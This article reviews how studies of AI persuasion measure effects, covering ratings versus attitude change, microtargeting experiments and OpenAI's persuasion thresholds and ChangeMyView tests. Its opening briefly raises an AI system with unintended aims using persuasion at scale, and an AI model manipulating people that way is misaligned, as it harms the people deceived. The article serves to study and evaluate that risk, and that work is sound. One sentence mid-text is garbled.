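# Perceived Argument Quality and Measured Attitude Change in Studies of AI Persuasion

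## What persuasion studies measure

Research on AI persuasion examines whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change what people think and do. Most studies are online experiments in which researchers pay hundreds or thousands of people to read a text written by a model or to chat with a model instructed to persuade them. The researchers then compare these people with others who read or discussed something else. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has run some of the largest experiments, and AI companies run their own. One concern is that political campaigns, scammers or an AI system with aims its developers did not intend could use AI persuasion on a large scale.

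In this literature, "persuasive" can mean that people rate an AI's messages highly or that the AI changes what they do. In *Working with AI to persuade*, Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023) selected good COVID-19 vaccination messages written by GPT-3, a model from 2020, and compared readers' reactions to these and to messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Readers rated the GPT-3 messages as more effective and as stronger arguments, but the study doesn't show whether they went on to get vaccinated. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people chat with an AI about the charity Save the Children and then let them give away any part of a £1 bonus. These participants gave about 21 pence more on average than people who had chatted about a neutral topic. That average includes any donations from people who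 disliked the chatbot.

### Four kinds of measure

The easiest measure to collect is *perceived persuasiveness*, a person's own rating of how convincing, strong or effective a message or speaker was. Health researchers usually call it perceived message effectiveness. They use it to choose among draft messages and to check how an audience is receiving a campaign, according to *Perceived communication effectiveness in implementation strategies*. In *Effectiveness of Narrative Messaging Styles about the Social Determinants of Health*, a Canadian study, participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 with statements such as "The message is convincing" and "This message presents a strong argument". Some scales also have readers predict how other people would respond. The one in *Exploring the Interplay Between Message Format, Need for Cognition and Personal Relevance* includes a question on whether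 inactive people of the reader's age would become more active after reading the material.

*Immediate attitude change* is the shift in a person's stated opinion right after a message or conversation. A typical item is "How much do you agree, from 0 to 100, that the government should do X?", which participants answer before and after the conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used three such items per issue with nearly 77,000 UK adults. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, used a five-point scale and three items about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. One item specified a payment of $1,500 per month.

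Measured attitude change, which compares a participant's answers before and after a conversation, is easy to confuse with the participant's own report of having changed. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), users reported after each conversation how much it had altered their views. These reports rate the conversation's influence, so they belong with perceived persuasiveness. People may misremember where they stood ten minutes earlier, and a polite participant can report a change that a comparison of the two answers would not show.

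*Durable attitude change* is the part of the shift that remains when researchers ask the same people the same questions weeks or months later. Measuring it only requires inviting participants back, but many don't respond. In the contest between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues got new answers five to ten months after the conversations from 2,782 people, about seven in ten of those who had discussed political issues.

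A *behavioural outcome* is something a participant does, as opposed to something they say they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides the most demanding example. After the chat, participants could open a real petition, enter their first name, last name and email address, accept email updates from the sponsoring organisation, and click to sign. Anyone who gave up partway counted as not having signed. The same experiments included a dull clicking task, in which each click earned three pence for the organisation. In Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), participants stated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after the interaction. They were then given two behavioural tasks, one that asked for a commitment in principle and one that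 involved money.

The boundary of this last category is a bit unclear. Carrillo and colleagues had participants divide an imaginary 100 euros between themselves and a charity, which is closer to a statement of intent than to a donation.

### From answers to an effect

Most of these experiments share one design. Participants first answer the outcome questions (the pre-measure). A computer then randomly assigns them to the treatment (a persuasive message or conversation) or to a control. Afterwards, everybody answers the same questions again (the post-measure) or gets the same chance to sign or donate. Randomisation makes the two groups alike on average before the treatment, so a gap between them afterwards is evidence of the treatment's effect.

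The better studies use an *active control*, a group that has the same kind of conversation about an unrelated topic. In the petition experiments, the control group chatted about subjects such as recycling or artificial sweeteners, and in the basic income experiment, it chatted about impressions of autumn. Comparing the groups cancels out the effects of typing to a chatbot for ten minutes and of seeing the same questions twice.

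The *treatment effect* is the average difference in outcome between the two groups:

$$\text{treatment effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{treatment}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is a group's average post-measure, or the share of the group that signed. The pre-measure does not appear in the formula, but researchers put it to use in the estimation. They typically fit a regression that predicts each person's final answer from their first answer and their group, and read the treatment effect off the group term. Taking out people's starting points removes a lot of noise. *Retention* is the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect in the same people:

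$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{treatment effect at follow-up}}{\text{immediate treatment effect}}$$

Suppose 100 people talk to a chatbot that argues for free bus travel and another 100 talk to it about gardening. All 200 rate their agreement with free bus travel from 0 to 100, can sign a petition at the end of the first session, and come back three months later.

| Group | Agreement before | Right after | Three months later | Signed the petition |
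|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chat | 50 | 62 | 55 | 30 of 100 |
| Gardening chat | 50 | 52 | 51 | 18 of 100 |

Agreement rose by 12 points among people who heard an argument, but it also rose by two points among people who heard none, so the immediate effect is 62 − 52 = 10 percentage points. At follow-up the effect is 55 − 51 = 4 points, which is 40% of the immediate effect. The effect on signing is 30 − 18 = 12 percentage points.

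A *percentage point* (pp) therefore has two meanings. On an attitude scale, it is one unit out of 100, and a 10 pp effect could come from everyone moving ten units or from a tenth of the people moving from 0 to 100. For a petition, it is one more signer per hundred people. Many papers instead divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation in the bus example is 25 points, the immediate effect is 10/25 = 0.4 standard deviations. Researchers can then compare effects on a five-point scale with effects on a 100-point scale, though the result also depends on how much the participants initially disagreed with each other.

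The choice of unit can change how large an effect looks. In the basic income experiment, one openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues also express this as 0.49 points on the five-point scale, which is about 12% of the distance from 1 to 5. They then treated the $1,500 item alone as a ballot, counting support as a yes and neutral or opposed answers as a no. By this measure, the same conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. A one-step move on the scale, from "neutral" to mild support, changes a no to a yes.

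Retention needs similar care because it is a ratio and doesn't measure the size of an effect. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36–42% of the immediate effect remained about a month after conversations with GPT-4o. In the contest with experts, which had a longer interval, retention was 14% for the AI and 5% for the human persuaders. The human persuaders' estimated effect fell from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 1.9), so their true retention could be zero or about a quarter.

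Controls also differ between studies, which readers can't see from the effect size alone. In Google DeepMind's tests, the control group reads information cards that favour one option, just as the model does. The effect that Akbulut and colleagues report is therefore what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, and it should be smaller than an effect measured against an unrelated chat about gardening. Ratings of persuasiveness have no natural zero, because nobody can rate a message before reading it. Researchers can only compare one message's score with another's.

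Two biases can distort all of these numbers. A *demand effect* is a change in answers or actions because participants guess what the researchers want, which is easy when the same question appears before and after a one-sided conversation. A *ceiling effect* is the understatement of an effect because people or scores are already near the top of the scale. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise only five points. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the ten issues for their first round of conversations partly for their middling public support, to avoid this effect.

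Persuasion measurements matter outside academia because of *dangerous-capability thresholds*, levels of measured ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards or limits. Anyone setting such a threshold for persuasion has to choose how to measure it before choosing a level.

### A meta-analysis that pooled the measures

The best illustration of what happens when researchers combine these outcomes is a meta-analysis from December 2025. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, gathered seven studies that compared LLMs directly with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants and supplied 12 estimates. To put them on one scale, Hölbling and colleagues used Hedges' g, the difference between the AI group and the human group in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. The pooled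 result was g = 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. In other words, they found no detectable difference. (This does not mean that the AI failed to persuade. The comparison group heard from humans, who were persuading too.)

The 12 estimates varied a good deal. I², the share of that variation that sampling error doesn't explain, was 76%.

The studies also measured different things. Four of the 12 outcomes were attitude change, three were support for a policy, and one was agreement with propaganda. One was an intention to act, one was compliance with the persuader, and two were ratings of perceived effectiveness. To address this, Hölbling and colleagues took from each study the outcome closest to an actual change in belief or behaviour. They preferred intentions and compliance to ratings, which they used only when a study reported nothing else. This is a sensible rule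 for choosing within a study, but the average still combined different kinds of outcomes across studies.

The two ratings come from the GPT-3 vaccine study, which Hölbling and colleagues filed under "attitude". The compliance figure comes from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, in which Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer two-option quiz questions correctly while a persuader in a chat window pushed them towards one of the answers. Quiz takers gave the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was pushing 67.5% of the time, against 59.9% for human persuaders who earned money for succeeding. Neither figure is itself a treatment effect, because persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and a quiz taker who ignored the chat would still comply about half the time. Measured from that baseline, the effects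 are roughly 17.5 percentage points for Claude and 10 for the humans. Whether a quiz answer is behaviour or belief is debatable, but a wrong answer reduced the participant's earnings, while a generous rating of a vaccine message did not.

The analysis cannot show whether the choice of measure explains why the estimates disagreed, because Hölbling and colleagues tested the LLM, the conversation format and the topic, but not the type of outcome. None of the three factors was significant on its own. Together they explained 82% of the variance between studies, but the combined model fits five differences to 12 data points, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be overfitted. The measures also differed by topic, since two of the four health estimates are ratings, while all six political ones are attitudes or policy support. The combined model shows LLMs doing better against humans on health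 than on politics, and part of that gap may come from what the researchers asked.

The pooled null result is out of date for current systems. The search behind it ended in May 2025, and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hackenburg and colleagues used models up to 2026 and found AI more persuasive than every group of humans they recruited. The pooling problem would remain even with newer studies. Averaging across measures is fairly harmless if the measures rise and fall together, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that attitudes and petition signing do. Using ratings when a study has nothing better is safe only if the messages people rate highly are also the ones that change their minds.

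## Whether ratings of a message predict its effect

Health campaigns have long assumed that the messages people rate as most convincing will have the most effect. An agency with ten draft anti-smoking ads and the money to air two can't wait to see which ones make people quit, so it asks a few hundred smokers how convincing each draft is and airs the two with the highest scores. Many researchers who study AI-written messages use similar questionnaires and make the same assumption. Health researchers have been arguing about it since at least 2007, and most of their arguments also apply to AI.

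### Comparing people and comparing messages

The standard evidence in favour of ratings comes from Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. They pooled 40 correlations between how effective people said a message was and their attitudes. The average was .41, where 0 would mean that ratings and attitudes were unrelated and 1 that they rose in lockstep. This figure includes a correction for attenuation, an upward adjustment for the noise in short questionnaires:

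$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability of ratings} \times \text{reliability of attitudes}}}$$

Reliability is the share of the variation in a scale's scores that isn't random error. If both scales had a reliability of .8, correcting for this error would raise an observed correlation of .33 to .41. Ratings would then still account for only about a sixth of the variation in attitudes (.41² ≈ .17).

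Dillard and colleagues concluded that ratings are valuable for developing campaigns, but asked whether the judgements were biased and which way the causation ran. Noar, Barker, Bell and Yzer later pooled six studies that followed people after they rated anti-tobacco messages. The ratings correlated at .26 with intentions to quit and at .20 with attempts to quit.

Daniel O'Keefe, a communication scholar, objected that none of these numbers is relevant to the agency's decision. They are correlations across people, so a positive one means that people who rate a message highly also tend to agree with it or act on it. The agency wants to compare ads, so it needs a *condition-level correlation*, which is a correlation across versions of a treatment. Each ad contributes one pair of numbers, its average rating and its average effect.

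Suppose four people read a glossy leaflet about donating blood and four others read a plain version. Each reader rates the leaflet out of 10, and researchers measure how much the reader's willingness to donate rises on a 100-point scale.

| Leaflet | Ratings | Average rating | Attitude change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glossy | 5, 6, 8, 9 | 7 | 2, 4, 8, 10 | 6 |
| Plain | 4, 5, 7, 8 | 6 | 4, 6, 10, 12 | 8 |

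Both lists give the readers in the same order, so the person who rated the glossy leaflet 5 changed their attitude by two points. Among people who read the same leaflet, a higher rating always goes with a larger change. Across all eight readers, the correlation between rating and attitude change is .82, twice the figure in the meta-analysis. Yet an agency that chose a leaflet by its ratings would print the glossy one, which has the smaller effect.

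The reason is visible in the sum from which a correlation is built. Let $R_{im}$ be the rating that reader $i$ gives leaflet $m$, let $C_{im}$ be that reader's attitude change, and let $n_m$ be the number of people who read leaflet $m$. Bars stand for averages. Then

$$\sum_{m,i}(R_{im}-\bar R)(C_{im}-\bar C)=\sum_{m,i}(R_{im}-\bar R_m)(C_{im}-\bar C_m)+\sum_m n_m(\bar R_m-\bar R)(\bar C_m-\bar C)$$

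With the numbers above, this is 36 = 40 − 4. The 40 comes from differences between people who read the same leaflet, and the −4 comes from the difference between the leaflets. Only the −4 matters to the agency, but the 40 outweighs it. This will often happen in practice, because smokers differ from each other much more than ten drafts of an anti-smoking ad do.

O'Keefe also suggested that people who rate ads highly might change more even if the ads do nothing, because they were already inclined to change. For example, a smoker who has already set a quit date might find an anti-smoking ad convincing and have quit six months later, while a committed smoker might find the same ad silly. Consistent with this, smokers who already plan to quit rate anti-smoking ads more highly than other smokers, and people who have had the HPV vaccine rate messages about it more favourably than people who haven't.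 The messages can't have caused the plans or vaccinations, which came first.

### How often ratings pick the better message

O'Keefe (2018) reviewed 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both ratings and actual persuasion. The higher-rated message was also the more effective one in 58% of the pairs, which is not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average condition-level correlation between ratings and actual persuasion was −.05.

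The 58% figure suggests that ratings predict persuasion poorly, but it is imprecise. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 66%. Even a perfect pretest would score below 100%, because the measure of actual persuasion is noisy too. Suppose that one ad truly moves attitudes by two points more than another, that 100 people watch each, and that their final attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points. The measured difference then has a standard error of 25 × √(2/100) ≈ 3.5 points, and the better ad comes out ahead only about 71% of the time, so a pretest that always identified the truly better ad would appear to be right in about 71% of such studies. Ratings may well contain some information about which message works better, though probably not enough to choose between two similar drafts.

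Joseph Cappella, another communication scholar, replied in the same year that ratings are a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. The dispute is about validity, because a scale that is valid for comparing people can be useless for comparing ads. An earlier experiment by Bigsby, Cappella and Seitz has this limitation. Each participant watched four anti-smoking ads, drawn at random from a pool of 100, and then reported their intention to quit. The researchers could check whether people who rated the ads highly also intended to quit, but they couldn't tell which of the four ads had affected that intention.

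Davis and Duke, who also replied to O'Keefe, pointed to the success of real-world public health campaigns. But a campaign can succeed with its second-best ad, and nobody finds out how the rejected ads would have performed.

A better pretest is to show different drafts to randomly assigned groups and measure the groups' attitudes. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, a review of 317 studies that compared 22 kinds of variation in messages, supports this approach. It found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether the outcome was attitudes, intentions or behaviour. It is unclear how far this applies to AI, since Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that attitudes and petition signing rise and fall together. The method also needs more participants, because one person can rate ten ads in a sitting, but a test of attitude change needs a separate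 group for each ad.

### Do ratings cause persuasion or follow from it?

People might change their minds because they find an ad convincing, or they might rate it highly because they had already changed their minds or agreed from the start. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (2007) covers five studies of this question. Two studied messages that appeal to fear, with 202 and 204 participants. Two more used 13 public service announcements, with 140 and 237 participants, and the last was an experiment with two announcements and 119 participants. The results of all five favoured the view that perceived effectiveness causes persuasion.

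I wouldn't be much of a clue if the analysis had left out a common cause.

Readiness to quit is the obvious candidate for a shared cause, because it would raise both the ratings and the attitudes. The first two studies used structural equation analysis, which compares how well different causal diagrams fit the same answers. Because those answers were collected at a single sitting, the analysis can't rule out a shared cause.

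Even if higher ratings did cause more attitude change, knowing this wouldn't help the agency much. In the leaflet example, each extra rating point could cause two extra points of attitude change in every reader. The plain leaflet would still change attitudes more, because it produces four more points of change than the glossy one at any given rating. Perhaps it contains a fact that people find dull but remember.

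The strongest recent evidence that ratings predict a message's effect comes from a three-week trial by Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (*Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, 2024). They randomly assigned 1,514 US adolescents to watch either ads from The Real Cost, a campaign against vaping, or control videos. Participants watched three videos at each of three visits, and a fourth visit measured how susceptible they were to vaping. The trial used ratings of the ad itself, called "message perceptions", and ratings of its influence on the viewer's own behaviour, called "effects perceptions". Baig (2021) gives "This ad makes me want to quit smoking" as an example of an effects item.

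The ads lowered susceptibility to vaping and got higher ratings of both kinds than the control videos. Ratings at the first visit predicted susceptibility at all four visits. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect occurs through an intermediate step, effects perceptions accounted for the whole effect of the ads.

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, cite this trial as evidence against O'Keefe's objection. It doesn't really answer his question, which was whether ratings can show which of two anti-vaping ads is more effective. Ma and colleagues compared anti-vaping ads with control videos, and it is easy to guess without ratings that the ads discourage vaping more. They also randomised the videos but not the ratings, so the teenagers who liked the ads best may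 have been those least interested in vaping. The mediation result concerns effects perceptions, which come close to a statement of intent, whereas the ratings in Karinshak and colleagues' vaccine study concerned the messages themselves.

### Messages tailored to the reader

In AI research, the choice of measure matters most in the debate about tailoring messages to individuals, also called microtargeting or personalisation. A language model can write a different message for every recipient at almost no cost. If tailored messages persuade much better than general ones, anyone with a database of personal details could gain a lot from using one.

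Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found, largely from ratings, that tailoring messages to their readers helps. They had GPT-3 write pairs of iPhone ads for people at opposite ends of a personality trait, such as one ad for extraverts and one for people who are "reserved and quiet". In the first study, 120 participants rated the ads in each pair against each other on 11-point scales and filled in a personality questionnaire. On average, a person one standard deviation more extraverted leaned 0.40 standard deviations further towards the extravert ad. The corresponding standardised coefficients were .36 for openness and .29 for conscientiousness, but tailoring to agreeableness had no significant effect.

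A repeat with 471 people gave smaller coefficients of .29 for extraversion, .16 for openness and .20 for conscientiousness. Some participants were told beforehand that an AI had written the ads, and others were also told that it had aimed them at different personalities. Neither disclosure made a significant difference. Matz and colleagues' studies had 1,788 participants in total and also covered trainers, exercise and climate policy. They concluded from all the studies that personalised messages have more influence than non-personalised ones. Their later studies measured effectiveness in other ways.

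Two further papers found the same pattern with real political ads from Facebook. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) used a language model to score ten ads by their appeal to people high in openness to experience. In samples of 440 and 804 people, participants rated ads higher when the ads' scores more closely matched their own openness. Carrella and colleagues then ran three studies, with 1,767 people in total, to test a pop-up warning that some of the ads matched the participant's personality. Participants rated the matching ads as more persuasive with or without the warning.

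Experiments that measured attitude change had different results. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, built a web application that inserted participants' demographic and political details into GPT-4's instructions during the survey. GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words on one of four issues. Some participants got a message that fitted their details, some got one written for a false profile, and others got a generic message, for which GPT-4 had no details and tried to make the best case. A control group provided the baseline. The effects, in percentage points, were as follows.

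| Issue | Correct profile | False profile | Generic message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though the difference was not significant (p = .226). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −3.6 to 0.8 points, so a large advantage for this kind of tailoring is unlikely. Each additional attribute given to GPT-4 added an estimated 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The row for renewable energy provides little evidence because support was extremely high to begin with, which probably left little room for any message to increase it.

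Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a different design in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Their two experiments concerned immigration (1,862 participants) and the role of teachers' political views in schools (1,819). GPT-4 always argued against the participant's initial position, using one of four methods: a generic message, a message tailored to the participant's traits and beliefs, a six-turn conversation, or a "motivational interview", which asks people to come up with their own reasons to change. Participants answered the same three policy questions before and after.

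Argyle and colleagues had predicted that the effects would increase in that order. Instead, the generic message, the tailored message and the argumentative conversation had similar effects, and motivational interviewing was often the weakest. Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 points. The experiments could reliably detect differences between strategies of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they could have missed a small gain from tailoring but not a large one.

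### The measure or the kind of tailoring

In a published letter, Teeny and Matz explained the conflict by arguing that a null result was to be expected because Hackenburg and Margetts had tailored messages to "simple sociodemographics" instead of "rich psychological characteristics". In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) called this argument puzzling, since party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes and are what real campaigns have on file. They also pointed out that they had measured attitude change directly, unlike several of the studies Teeny and Matz cited.

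Most of the studies differ in both the measure and the kind of tailoring, so either could be responsible. Hackenburg and Margetts happened to apply both measures to the same messages, which helps separate the two explanations. After giving their opinion on the issue, participants were asked who would find the message most persuasive, from someone very different from themselves to someone very similar. People who had read a tailored message were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of the generic message to answer "somewhat similar" (p = .001), but their attitudes had not moved any further.

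This is decent evidence that the measure matters, but the effect is small, and the question was about *whom* a message would persuade, not how much. People may recognise that a message is written for someone like them without being more persuaded by it. The same could be true of the iPhone ads, since an extravert can easily tell which of two ads is for extraverts.

The other half of the test would be an experiment that tailors messages to people's psychology and measures attitude change. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes close. The study recruited 266 US adults, most of whom debated a controversial topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which began by opposing their view. One version of the chatbot was given the participant's demographics, openness to change, need for closure and one-sentence self-description. Opinions moved by 0.93 points on a five-point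 scale after debates with this version and by 0.87 points after debates with the standard one. With just over 80 people in each group, the data are still compatible with a 0.4-point advantage for tailoring. The study also analysed the absolute size of each change, so a participant who moved away from the chatbot's position counts the same as one who moved towards it. It therefore doesn't settle whether psychological tailoring changes attitudes more than a generic message does.

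The choice of measure can't explain one result. Carrella and colleagues describe an experiment that measured changes in opinion after people debated either another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 with access to personal information raised the odds of opinion change by 81.7% relative to human opponents. Its advantage was much smaller without the information, so the information seemed to help.

A third difference between the studies is what they compared. In the iPhone studies, people compared an ad that matched their personality with an ad for the opposite personality, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts mainly compared a matching message with a generic one. Their comparison of correct and false profiles is closer to the iPhone design, and tailoring looks better there than it does against a generic message. The correct profile was ahead by 4.83 to 3.12 points on average, which is not significant (p = .152),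 and by 5.62 to 0.96 on NATO, which is significant. A message tailored to the wrong person seems to be less persuasive, at least on some issues, but this doesn't show that a correctly tailored message beats a good general argument. Matching the comparisons removes part of the apparent conflict between the studies, and the difference in measures probably explains part of the rest.

### Judging one's own change

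Researchers could try to avoid this problem by asking people directly whether a message changed their minds, as Carrillo and colleagues did. Pollsters often ask such questions, but *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) shows how misleading the answers can be. In 2017, a polling firm asked 575 Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the US Senate, and 29% answered "more likely". These voters probably meant that they supported Moore despite the allegations.

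This is called *response substitution*: people use the question they are asked to answer a different one they would rather answer. Here, they report how much support they have instead of how much it changed. When Matz and colleagues asked people to compare two ads, they were worried that a question about changed opinions would pick up what participants already thought.

Graham and Coppock tested self-reports against randomised experiments. In one case, participants read a profile of a little-known Republican state legislator, including an accusation of sexual harassment that he denied. Among Democrats, 87% said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. Other participants read the profile either with or without the accusation and rated their support on a seven-point scale. The accusation changed Democrats' support by only 0.02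 points, presumably because few of them would have voted for him anyway. Republicans' support fell by two points, so the self-reports were wrong about which party the accusation affected more.

The direction of self-reported change was wrong in 12 of 20 cases, covering ten pieces of information and two parties. Random guessing would be wrong in about ten, so people's reports contained roughly no information about which way they had moved. When participants could first state how much they supported the politician or policy, the share who then reported any change fell by 10 percentage points, as expected if many had been using the question about change to express their support.

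Graham and Coppock recommend a different format. Participants state their opinion and then guess what it would have been if they hadn't known the information, and the researcher takes the difference. The estimated effect had the wrong direction in only 3 of 20 cases. This comparison somewhat overstates the format's accuracy, because its estimates reuse some of the same answers as the experimental benchmark. Even so, the guesses differed significantly from the benchmark in 6 of the 20 cases. The format is reasonable for events that nobody can randomise, such as a scandal that has already happened. Studies of AI persuasion don't need it, because researchers can assign people to a control group.

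In the debate experiment by Jiang and colleagues, participants judged how close the chatbot's position was to their own at the start and at the end. The researchers concluded that people can't accurately perceive an AI's influence. With the standard chatbot, the measured gap closed by about 1.8 points on a five-point scale, or 44% of the scale's length, while participants perceived a narrowing of about 2.3 points on a nine-point scale, or 29%. But the narrowing came mostly from the chatbot, whose stance shifted by 1.2 points towards the participants' views. The participants' own opinions did not change significantly more than those of a control group that read a fixed statement. People underestimated how far the chatbot had moved towards them, which is a different mistake from overlooking its influence on their own views.

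The same experiment allows a small comparison of ratings and opinion change within AI conversations. Participants could mark individual replies as persuasive, and a GPT-4.1 classifier labelled the strategy in each reply and whether the participant's next message showed a change of stance. Among the 73 people who changed their opinion, replies that drew on personal stories were rated best, with half marked as persuasive. Questions about real organisations or sources were most often followed by a change of stance, at 83%. Logical arguments preceded a change half the time, but participants marked only 34% of them as persuasive. The strategies were not randomised, and the classifier's strategy labels were only about 73% accurate, so a randomised experiment could easily produce a different ranking. One participant marked a reply built around their own examples as persuasive but became more convinced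 of their original view.

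## OpenAI's persuasion threshold and its tests

In December 2023, OpenAI set a threshold for how persuasive a model could be before the company would hold back its release. From September 2024, it tested models against this threshold largely with ratings, which O'Keefe had found to be a poor guide to which of two messages changes more minds. It dropped the threshold in April 2025. The models from that period are long out of date, but OpenAI has not set another threshold for persuasion.

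### Four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) addressed four kinds of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models that act autonomously, and persuasion. The persuasion category covered models convincing people to change their beliefs or to act. OpenAI graded a model by the kind of human persuasion it could match. It reasoned that strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation with a canvasser or a polished podcast, takes people a lot of effort, while a model could produce it at almost no cost.

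| Level | What the model's content can match or achieve | Outcome named |
|---|---|---|
| Low | "reading a low-quality article" | None |
| Medium | "typical human-written content", such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper | None |
| High | "a country-wide change agent" | None |
| Critical | "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that goes against their interests | Action |

OpenAI specified an outcome only for the Critical level. It defined the other three by "persuasive effectiveness", which could mean a change in belief, an action or both. Its reasons for the levels suggest that it cared about actions at every level, since it wrote that a Medium model could help scammers and get-out-the-vote campaigns and that a High one could dramatically affect elections. The High level is also very hard to test. To compare a model with a country-wide change agent, researchers would need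 to know how much that person had changed the country, and they have no control group for a whole country.

If a model reached the High level, OpenAI would not release it until safety measures, such as training it to refuse certain requests, had reduced the risk to Medium. If it reached Critical, OpenAI would also stop developing it until the risk was down to High.

OpenAI included a mock scorecard, with placeholders instead of numbers, to illustrate how it might assign a level. It imagined testing whether a model's articles shift political beliefs more than human articles do, and whether a long-running conversation with a digital "friend" shifts them more when the friend is a model. Other imagined tests would record whether people donated to charity, installed a browser extension or entered their passwords on a fake login page. All of these tests would measure attitude change or behaviour,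 and none would ask people to rate a message.

### An early test of opinion change

OpenAI's first published persuasion results came fairly close to this plan. They appeared in August 2024 in the *GPT-4o System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the model. Participants read articles by GPT-4o or chatted with it about political topics, and OpenAI compared the effect on their opinions with that of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive overall, but it beat the human articles in three of 12 comparisons. Under thresholds OpenAI had registered in advance, this put GPT-4o's text just above the line between Low and Medium.

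OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice separately, measuring its effect on the hypothetical party preferences of more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. Audio clips of GPT-4o had 78% of the effect of clips by humans, and conversations with it had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later, the effects were 0.8% for the conversations and −0.72% for the clips, so little of the shift seems to have lasted. Readers can't calculate the exact share because OpenAI reported the immediate effects only as percentages of the human ones. It classed the voice version as Low for persuasion.

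A month later, OpenAI published results for its next models from a different set of tests. It may have changed tests partly for speed, since it later wrote that more frequent releases required evaluations that scale.

### ChangeMyView

The main new test used r/ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit with four million members. People post an opinion there, such as that guests should take off their shoes, and others try to talk them out of it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". OpenAI's *o1 System Card* of September 2024, which covers the models o1-preview and o1-mini, gives the procedure:

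1. OpenAI collected existing posts from the forum, together with persuasive replies that people had written.
2. It prompted its models to write their own replies to the posts.
3. Human evaluators saw a post with either a human or an AI reply, and graded how persuasive the reply was from 1 to 5 using a rubric.
4. From 3,000 of these evaluations, OpenAI calculated how often a randomly chosen AI reply would get a higher grade than a randomly chosen human reply.

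It called the result the model's persuasiveness percentile:

$$\text{percentile} = 100 \times P(\text{grade of AI reply} > \text{grade of human reply})$$

Suppose ten human replies have the grades 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and every reply by a model gets a 4. The model beats eight of the ten human replies, ties with one and loses to one. Its percentile is 80 if a tie counts as a loss and 85 if it counts as half a win. (OpenAI's description doesn't cover ties, which must be common on a five-point scale.)

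OpenAI published further results in the *o1 System Card* (December 2024), the *o3-mini System Card* (January 2025), and the *Deep research System Card* (February 2025). Deep research is an agent that searches the web and writes long reports.

| Published | Model | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 50.2 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 69.5 |
| September 2024 | GPT-4o | 78.1 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 81.8 |
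| December 2024 | GPT-4o, o1-mini, o1-preview, o1 | about 80–90 |
| January 2025 | GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini | about 80–90 |
| February 2025 | Deep research and earlier models | about 80–90 |

The September figures for o1-mini and o1-preview are for the versions with safety measures. Without them, the models scored 68.4 and 75.7.

Oddly, o1-mini rose from just under 70 to between 80 and 90 in three months. OpenAI warned that results might differ slightly from the earlier ones because it had used a newer GPT-4o and the final version of o1-preview, but neither change explains a jump of ten points or more for o1-mini. A different sample of human replies or different evaluators could explain it, in which case part of the apparent progress since September would not reflect improvement in the models.

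### The threshold and the ratings

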